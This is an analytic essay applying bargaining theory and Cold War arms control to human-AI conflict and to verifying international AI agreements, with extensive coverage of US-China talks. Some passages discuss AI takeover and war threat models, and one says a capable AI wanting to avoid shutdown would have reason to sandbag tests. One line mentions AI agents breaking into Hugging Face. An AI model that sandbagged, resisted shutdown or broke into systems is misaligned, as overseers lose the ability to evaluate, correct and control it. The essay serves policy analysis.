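In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2026), the philosopher Simon Goldstein treats a conflict between humans and AI systems of roughly human ability as a bargaining problem. He starts from Fearon's work on why states fight when a deal would leave both better off. Suppose each side has a 50% chance of winning a war that destroys 20% of the resources they are fighting over. War is then worth 40% of the original total to each side, so any division that gives both more than 40% is better for both than war.

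The two sides may still fail to agree. If each thinks it has a 70% chance of winning, each will insist on at least 56% of what is in dispute, and the two demands will add up to more than 100%. Goldstein thinks such disagreement is especially likely because nobody can translate an AI's test scores into its chance of winning a war, and there has never been such a war to learn from. Many people may also refuse to believe that an AI can be a serious opponent.

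Fearon's commitment problem would also arise, because humans would be tempted to fight AI systems early, before the systems grew more powerful. Some deals would themselves shift the balance of power and so change what each side could demand next. For example, accepting an off-switch would weaken an AI, while winning the right to improve itself would strengthen it.

Goldstein also worries that a war would be hard to limit. Human enemies sometimes spare each other's cities because each has cities to lose, but AI systems may have no cities or civilians. In his example, holding back is worth 0.4 to a side if its opponent also holds back and 0 if the opponent fights all out. Fighting all out is worth 0.3 if the opponent holds back and 0.1 if it doesn't. A side should therefore hold back only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do so.

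Goldstein suggests making restraint easier by giving AI systems a territory, perhaps Antarctica, or by publishing a list that matches each human city to a cluster of computers that would be destroyed in retaliation for an attack on it. The list is deterrence by punishment, and it would work only if the AI valued those computers, which an AI with copies elsewhere might not.

### Giving AI something to lose

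Salib and Goldstein argue that threatening AI systems with legal penalties would achieve little, because a misaligned AI already expects its developers to switch it off or retrain it for having goals they do not want. This is the problem of assurance that Schelling described.

To solve this, they would let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as corporations do. They do not think a right against being switched off would be enough, since humans could not credibly promise to honour it as AI improved. Courts could enforce billions of small trades, such as computing time in exchange for a cancer drug, but not a treaty against destroying humanity, because nobody would be left to sue. Both sides would lose future trades by fighting.

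The table below uses invented payoffs to show how this could change the incentives.

| Outcome for one side | Without trade | With trade |
|---|---|---|
| Both stay peaceful | 3 | 8 |
| It attacks alone | 4 | 4 |
| Both attack | 1 | 1 |
| Only the other attacks | 0 | 0 |

Without trade, each side does better by attacking, no matter what the other does. With trade, peace is the better choice if the other side is more than 20% likely to stay peaceful. If trade raised the value of peace only to 5, the threshold would be 50%. Trade therefore reduces the trust needed for peace, but a side that is sure the other will attack should still attack first. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) similarly describes one stable outcome in which both sides are peaceful and another in which both attack.

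Giving AI systems rights could also make a dangerous one harder to stop. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) argues that it need not, because courts already balance rights against each other, and the law could let humans switch off an AI with rights if they followed a fair procedure. *Against Coercion* (2026) would give AI systems much stronger rights, with inalienable ownership of their weights and the computers they need to exist. That would be hard to combine with an off-switch, and humans would lose much of their leverage over AI systems.

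### An opponent too strong to threaten

Goldstein limits his argument to AI of roughly human ability. He says models of conflict do not apply when the stronger side risks almost nothing, as when people step on ant-hills. Salib and Goldstein also set aside the most capable AI systems, which might neither need nor fear humans.

Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, works out when this problem begins. In his model, an AI that does not care about humans leaves them better off than they were before AI only if

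*x* < (1 − θ) + γ

Here *x* is the share of resources that humans need to be as well off as before, 1 − θ is the share of the AI's output that depends on human help, and γ is the share that humans could destroy in a conflict. If AI makes resources ten times as productive in human hands, humans need 10% of them. Suppose 30% of the AI's output depends on humans, and they could destroy another 5%. Their leverage is then 35%, so a deal that leaves them at least as well off as before is possible. If the AI stops needing their help, their leverage falls to 5%, which is less than the 10% they need.

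The AI's growth also weakens the threat of destruction. If humans can destroy 10 units of output, an AI that produces 50 would lose 20%, but one that produces 1,000 would lose only 1%. To keep deterring it, humans would need a threat that grew with the AI, such as a way to disable most of its data centres. They might hesitate to carry out that threat, because by then their own hospitals and food supplies might depend on the same data centres.

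Matthew Barnett argued in *Consider granting AIs freedom* (2024) that an AI that no longer needs humans has less reason to harm them. Mohseni agrees that humans would be safe if the AI could get everything it wanted without taking anything from them. But an AI with unlimited goals would want their land and energy too, and it could outbid them without starting a war. Mohseni assumes in his model that AI would have such goals and that human leverage shrinks as AI improves.

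Mohseni advises building ways to hold AI to its promises while people can still stop its development, because later deals will reflect the AI's greater power. He also warns against stopping an AI only because it has become very capable. Every capable AI that wanted to keep running, including a friendly one, would then have a reason to do badly on tests.

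## What can Cold War arms control contribute?

Threats can keep a rival from acting, but they leave both sides armed and suspicious. During the Cold War the superpowers therefore also bargained over the weapons themselves. In their book on arms control, Schelling and Halperin argued that enemies can share an interest in making war less likely, less destructive and cheaper to prepare for. They can share this interest without trusting each other, but each side usually needs some way to verify that the other is keeping the deal.

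### What the Cold War agreements did

In June 1946, only the United States had atomic bombs. Its delegate to a new United Nations commission, Bernard Baruch, presented a plan to prevent a nuclear arms race. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous atomic activity in the world and inspect every country. Once this system was working, the United States would give up its bombs. The Soviet Union wanted the United States to destroy its bombs first and everyone to work out the controls later. The commission backed Baruch by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan could not work without Soviet consent.

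The order of the steps was a real difficulty because Soviet leaders would have had to let inspectors in while the United States kept its bombs, relying on an American promise to disarm later. Stalin was already building a bomb and would probably have refused any version, but a less suspicious government could also have objected to that order. In CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development*, the Carnegie scholar Leia Wang says China's leaders are similarly suspicious about AI and see calls to slow it down as an American effort "to assert its technological dominance".

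The Cuban missile crisis exposed a simpler problem, which was slow communication. Khrushchev's conciliatory letter of 26 October 1962 took nearly 12 hours to reach Washington in full. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a hotline. They used a teleprinter link so that leaders had time to think and translators could work from a text. During the Arab-Israeli war of 1967, President Johnson used it to tell Moscow that American planes were flying out to help the *Liberty*, a damaged American ship. The hotline was easy to agree on because it required neither side to limit weapons or reveal secrets. It let a government quickly explain something its rival could already see, though it couldn't ensure that the explanation was true.

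By the late 1960s, American and Soviet warships were shadowing and aiming guns at each other, and sometimes colliding. In 1968 a Soviet bomber crashed into the Norwegian Sea after flying low past an American aircraft carrier. The 1972 Incidents at Sea agreement required captains to keep clear of the other side's formations, signal their intentions and stop simulating attacks. It didn't require either navy to give up ships, and it needed no inspections because the crews affected by a violation could see it themselves. Officers from both navies met every year to review complaints, and they kept meeting in the early 1980s when relations were otherwise very bad.

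The ABM Treaty and the SALT I agreement, both signed by the United States and the Soviet Union in May 1972, limited forces central to the nuclear balance. Missile defences undermined arms-race stability because if one side built them, the other would build more missiles to get through. The ABM Treaty allowed each side only two defensive sites, later one, with up to 100 interceptors at each. SALT I froze the number of missile launchers for five years. By then the Soviet Union had roughly caught up, so a freeze would no longer keep it behind. Both sides could also count silos by satellite, without inspectors on the ground, and each promised not to interfere with the other's satellites.

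Reconnaissance satellites could catch a large violation. In 1983 the United States spotted a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the ABM Treaty did not allow one. The Soviet Union admitted the violation in 1989. But satellites could not count the warheads inside a missile's nose, so negotiators limited launchers instead. Both sides then put several warheads on each missile, and their arsenals kept growing under the limit.

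The INF Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km, and the two sides destroyed 2,692 of them. Many of these missiles travelled on trucks, and satellites could easily miss one in a shed. Each side therefore let the other's inspectors visit its bases at short notice. For 13 years American inspectors also watched the gates of a factory at Votkinsk, because the Soviet Union made a permitted missile there whose first stage closely resembled that of a banned one.

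The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned a whole class of missiles, which helped because a single missile was enough to prove a violation. Gorbachev also helped by agreeing to admit foreign inspectors and to set aside the dispute over American missile defence. Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge* recounts how that dispute had wrecked his 1986 summit with Reagan at Reykjavik. The inspections ended in 2001. The United States later accused Russia of deploying a banned missile, and withdrew from the treaty in 2019.

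### Inspectors can see too much

The United States had asked for the right to inspect almost any site at short notice. When the Soviet Union became more willing to agree, American officials had to consider the prospect of Soviet officers inspecting American weapons plants, and they reduced their demands.

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that inspectors must see enough to catch cheating, but what they see may also help their government plan an attack. A deal is possible only if some level of openness is high enough to catch cheating and low enough to keep the inspected state safe, and often no such level exists. Coe and Vaynman estimate that such failures account for almost 40% of the world's arming over the past two centuries. In one of their cases, Iraq in the 1990s, leaders feared that UN weapons inspections would help the United States choose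 targets, and American intelligence agencies did use the inspections to spy on Iraq.

An invented example shows how the range of workable deals can disappear. Suppose inspectors have a chance *t* of catching a state that cheats, and *t* rises with openness. The state gains 10 if it cheats successfully and loses 10 if inspectors catch it, so it has no reason to cheat once *t* reaches 50%. The agreement saves the state 8, but openness also exposes it to attack or theft, a loss of 12*t*. It will therefore accept any *t* up to 67%, and a deal can work anywhere between 50% and 67%. If the loss from exposure were greater than 16*t*, the state would accept only a *t* below 50%, and no deal would work.

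Now suppose successful cheating is worth 30, because the cheater might dominate everyone else. Then *t* must be at least 75%, which is more openness than the state will accept, so no deal is possible.

This is a serious problem for limits on superintelligence, where a state could gain enormously by cheating. Exposure may also be worse than with missiles, because an inspector who examines an AI model closely enough to judge it might be able to copy it, whereas a missile inspector cannot leave with the missile. Better inspection methods could help. If the state lost only 6*t* from exposure, it would accept even full openness, and a deal would be possible again.

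Even talks raise this problem on a small scale. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) cites former officials who say that talks on AI safety would give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. This argument may win support for the talks in Washington, but it gives Chinese officials a reason to say as little as possible.

### How AI differs from missiles

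| | Missiles | AI chips | Trained AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a satellite see them? | Silos, yes; missiles in sheds, no | Large data centres, yes; single chips, no | No |
| Civilian use | Almost none | Most of their use | Most of their use |
| Usual owner | A government | A company | A company |
| Time between generations | Many years | One or two years | Months |
| What it takes to make another | A missile factory | An advanced chip plant | Copying a file |

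Limits on a technology do more harm to civilians when it is dual use, meaning that it has both civilian and military uses. A country could scrap its medium-range missiles without hurting its hospitals or banks, but scrapping its data centres would hurt both. Dual use also makes violations harder to recognise, because a company can train a medical model and a hacking model on the same computers.

Private ownership of AI means that a government negotiates over technology it only partly controls. Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, thinks people overstate how much this and the speed of change hinder an agreement. Companies already publish some of their standards and testing practices, so an agreement can refer to them more easily than to a secret weapons programme. AI changes quickly, but armed forces take years to integrate it, so an agreement reached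 now would not be out of date in a few months.

This reply is good if the agreement covers AI in nuclear command or in drones, but weaker for superintelligence, because a company could lose control of an AI, or start an intelligence recursion, before any military had adopted the technology.

### Counting chips

Chips are the part of AI most like a missile launcher. Few companies can make the most advanced ones, and a large training run needs tens of thousands of them. Nvidia's H100 can do roughly 10^15 calculations a second. If it manages 40% of that in practice, a training run of 10^26 calculations, the size above which California's 2025 law on frontier AI applies, would take 30,000 H100s about 96 days.

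Under an agreement that bans such runs, a country might declare 100 large data centres, and inspectors might visit 20 of them each year, chosen at random. If one site were breaking the rules, they would have a 20% chance of visiting it in the first year and a 67% chance (1 − 0.8^5) within five years. These odds depend heavily on what the violator does.

| Violation | Chance of finding it in one year | Chance within five years |
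|---|---|---|
| At one declared site | 20% | 67% |
| At one declared site, and inspectors recognise it only half the time | 10% | 41% |
| Spread over five declared sites | 68% | 99.7% |
| At an undeclared site | 0% | 0% |

Even a 67% chance of finding the violator within five years is of little use against a project that takes months. A 96-day run could start and finish between two visits, unless the computers keep records that inspectors can check later. If spies could narrow the search to 25 sites, the same 20 visits would find the violator 80% of the time.

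The inspectors would also need a very accurate count. A 1% undercount of an arsenal of 1,550 warheads would miss about 16, too few to disarm a country with a secure second strike. The same error in a count of five million chips would miss 50,000, more than enough for the banned run. A small hidden stock also becomes more valuable as the legal limit falls, as in Schelling's missile duel.

A count of the chips inside a country can miss many of the chips it uses. According to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, forecast that by the end of 2027 China would get nearly a third of its advanced compute from rented data centres abroad and another 7% from smuggled chips. A count of the chips China legally bought and installed at home could miss about 40% of its advanced compute. New American restrictions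 may change these figures, but they may also encourage smuggling.

Compute limits also share a weakness with SALT I, which counted launchers and worked less well once each could carry several warheads. Counting chips similarly works less well as programmers get more out of each one. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. If that continued, a model that took 30,000 chips to train could be trained on 3,750 two years later. Negotiators would have to keep lowering the limit, and each reduction would affect more ordinary businesses.

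### Checking what the chips are doing

Because most uses of a data centre are harmless, inspectors need to know what its chips are computing as well as how many there are. Yonadav Shavit proposed one method in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model it was training. Inspectors would later examine a random sample of chips, and the developer would have to show that the snapshots came from training it had declared. Inspectors could check this by rerunning short pieces of the training.

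Sampling chips works much better than sampling buildings when the violation is large. If 30,000 of five million registered chips took part in a secret run, inspectors who picked 500 chips at random would have a 95% chance of picking at least one of them. But this requires that the register be complete and that the violator be unable to alter the data saved on the chips.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification, including security features inside chips, separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and protection for whistleblowers. Several layers are useful because a state would have to defeat all of them to cheat undetected. But Baker and colleagues say that many of the technologies do not exist yet or have not been seriously tested.

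Some of the unsolved problems are technical. A state that owns a data centre has plenty of time to take a monitoring device apart, and few defences survive that. Most chips already in use lack the proposed security features. China may also rely less on foreign chips in future, and American security features would not cover chips it builds itself. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that China was ordering few of the Nvidia chips it was allowed to buy while it tried to build its own, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

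Training is also getting harder to define. Companies now improve models partly by letting them attempt many tasks and rewarding the successes. Most of the computing in that process goes into running the models, which can look much like serving customers from the outside.

Verification also faces the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe, since an inspector who reruns someone's training may learn how to copy it. Nuclear scientists worked on a similar problem when they needed to confirm that a container held a real warhead without revealing the warhead's design. They built devices that measured radiation but showed only a red or green light. An AI version might be a computer, trusted by both sides, that reran the training and reported only whether it matched the declaration, though each side would worry that the other had tampered with it. The United States and Russia never adopted the radiation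 devices in a treaty, even after years of joint work, so the AI version will probably take a long time too.

### Where the talks stand

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor. Perry World House says that Russia's war in Ukraine and American worries about China's nuclear build-up obstructed efforts to extend it, and doubts that the Cold War model can work for three nuclear peers. One reason it might fail is that if the United States wants as many warheads as Russia and China together, and Russia wants as many as the United States and China together, they can't both get what they want unless China has none.

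On 19 November 2026, Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen and repeated Reagan and Gorbachev's 1985 declaration that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable and announced no arms control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). China has always refused three-way talks on reductions because its arsenal is much smaller than those of the United States and Russia. The INF Treaty followed two years after the 1985 declaration, but American and Soviet negotiators were already meeting when Reagan and Gorbachev made the declaration.

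The United States and China have gone a little further on AI. Their officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss its risks, and that November Biden and Xi agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". In September 2026 officials discussed AI for the first time in the two countries' regular trade consultations, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026). Later that month Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and what the White House calls a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the dialogue was to meet by November.

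Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen, and UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that officials would hold a separate round of talks on 27 November. The results made public before then came from the presidents' meeting and were limited. Bessent said on 20 November that the two presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. This goes well beyond the 2024 pledge on nuclear weapons, but no written statement from the talks included it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. China's state news agency reported only that Xi had spoken of keeping AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

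Trump said that he and Xi favoured at least some minimal limits on AI, but when asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not discussed definitions (張, 2026, *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事*). Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* asks whether it would be enough for a commander to approve a whole operation, or whether a person would have to confirm each strike. If approving the operation were enough, a commander could approve a campaign in the morning and leave software to choose the targets all day.

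A pledge of human control is nearly impossible to verify, because satellite images can't show whether an officer thought about a decision or just pressed a button. Leaders may still keep the pledge for nuclear weapons, since they have their own reasons not to give up the decision to use them. Those reasons are weaker in a fast battle, where waiting for a human to decide may mean losing.

BOL News reports that experts from the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have suggested more precise rules in unofficial talks. Melanie Sisson of Brookings proposed that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on another country's nuclear command systems or important infrastructure. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University proposed similar limits, a shared definition of "meaningful human control" and a military hotline for AI incidents. Officials could use the hotline to say whether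 an operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. Neither government has adopted these proposals.

Sisson's rule improves on a general promise of human control by naming targets that an AI should never attack by itself. A victim would know that someone had broken into its nuclear command system, but might not know whether a human had ordered the attack. A simpler ban on all cyberattacks against such systems would avoid that question, but both governments may want to keep the option of launching them.

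### Confidence-building or arms control?

Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, calls the dialogue and the incident channel confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that help rivals communicate and so reduce the risk of accidental escalation. She argues that they are not arms control, because they would not restrain either country's AI or change the balance between the two countries, and they include no means of enforcement or verification.

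This description is right, and the hotline and the Incidents at Sea agreement show that such measures can be useful. But the AI channel still lacks the specifics that made those two work. The Incidents at Sea agreement set out which manoeuvres were forbidden, while the American and Chinese governments have not said what counts as an AI incident. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asks whether a stolen model or a market crash would count, and who would staff each end of the line.

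A hotline also helps only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China declined a call from the American defence secretary. Even an honest answer may be wrong, as an American one could have been in the days before OpenAI knew that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Hotlines would work better if AI companies had to report such incidents quickly to their own governments.

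The US and Chinese militaries already have an arrangement closer to the Incidents at Sea agreement. Their officers met in Shanghai in November to review rules for encounters between ships and aircraft, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). They could use these talks to add rules for uncrewed vessels, such as how they should signal a malfunction. These rules would probably be easier to agree on than a definition of superintelligence, and each side could see whether the other complied.

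Supporters of binding limits want much more than this. Barnett and Scher, for example, favour an international halt to superintelligence development. Their strongest point is that a hotline does not slow a race. If the main danger is that somebody loses control of a superintelligence, explaining smaller incidents more quickly will not prevent it. But the political conditions for a halt are poor. Kyle Chan of Brookings told The Straits Times that an AI arms control treaty was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a consultancy in Beijing, told CBS News that a grand agreement might not even be the right frame for engaging China.

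Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment suggests "AI safety in parallel", in which each country reduces the risks for its own sake, whatever the other does. This should work for precautions that benefit a country even if its rival doesn't take them, such as keeping unreliable software out of nuclear warning systems or dangerous models away from terrorists. It doesn't help with precautions that would make a country fall behind in the race. A government that would slow down only if its rival did too needs an agreement and some way to check compliance.

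Other critics reject the comparison with nuclear weapons altogether. Michael Horowitz argued in 2018 that AI is a general-purpose technology, more like the combustion engine than a weapon. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), argue that restricting access to AI is impractical because the knowledge is already widespread. They argue that governments should concentrate on making society more resilient to misuse.

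Nobody can count AI models the way negotiators counted missiles, but Cold War arms control can still be a useful comparison. Ships are also a general-purpose technology, and the Incidents at Sea agreement limited a few dangerous things that captains did with them rather than the number of ships. The agreement made sense even though each navy wanted the best ships it could get.

The critics' argument is stronger against a treaty on compute, which would need verification methods that do not exist yet. Research on verification is still worth funding, even if no such treaty looks likely. The superpowers built spy satellites in the early 1960s to find each other's missiles, and they could verify SALT I years later only because they already had those satellites.
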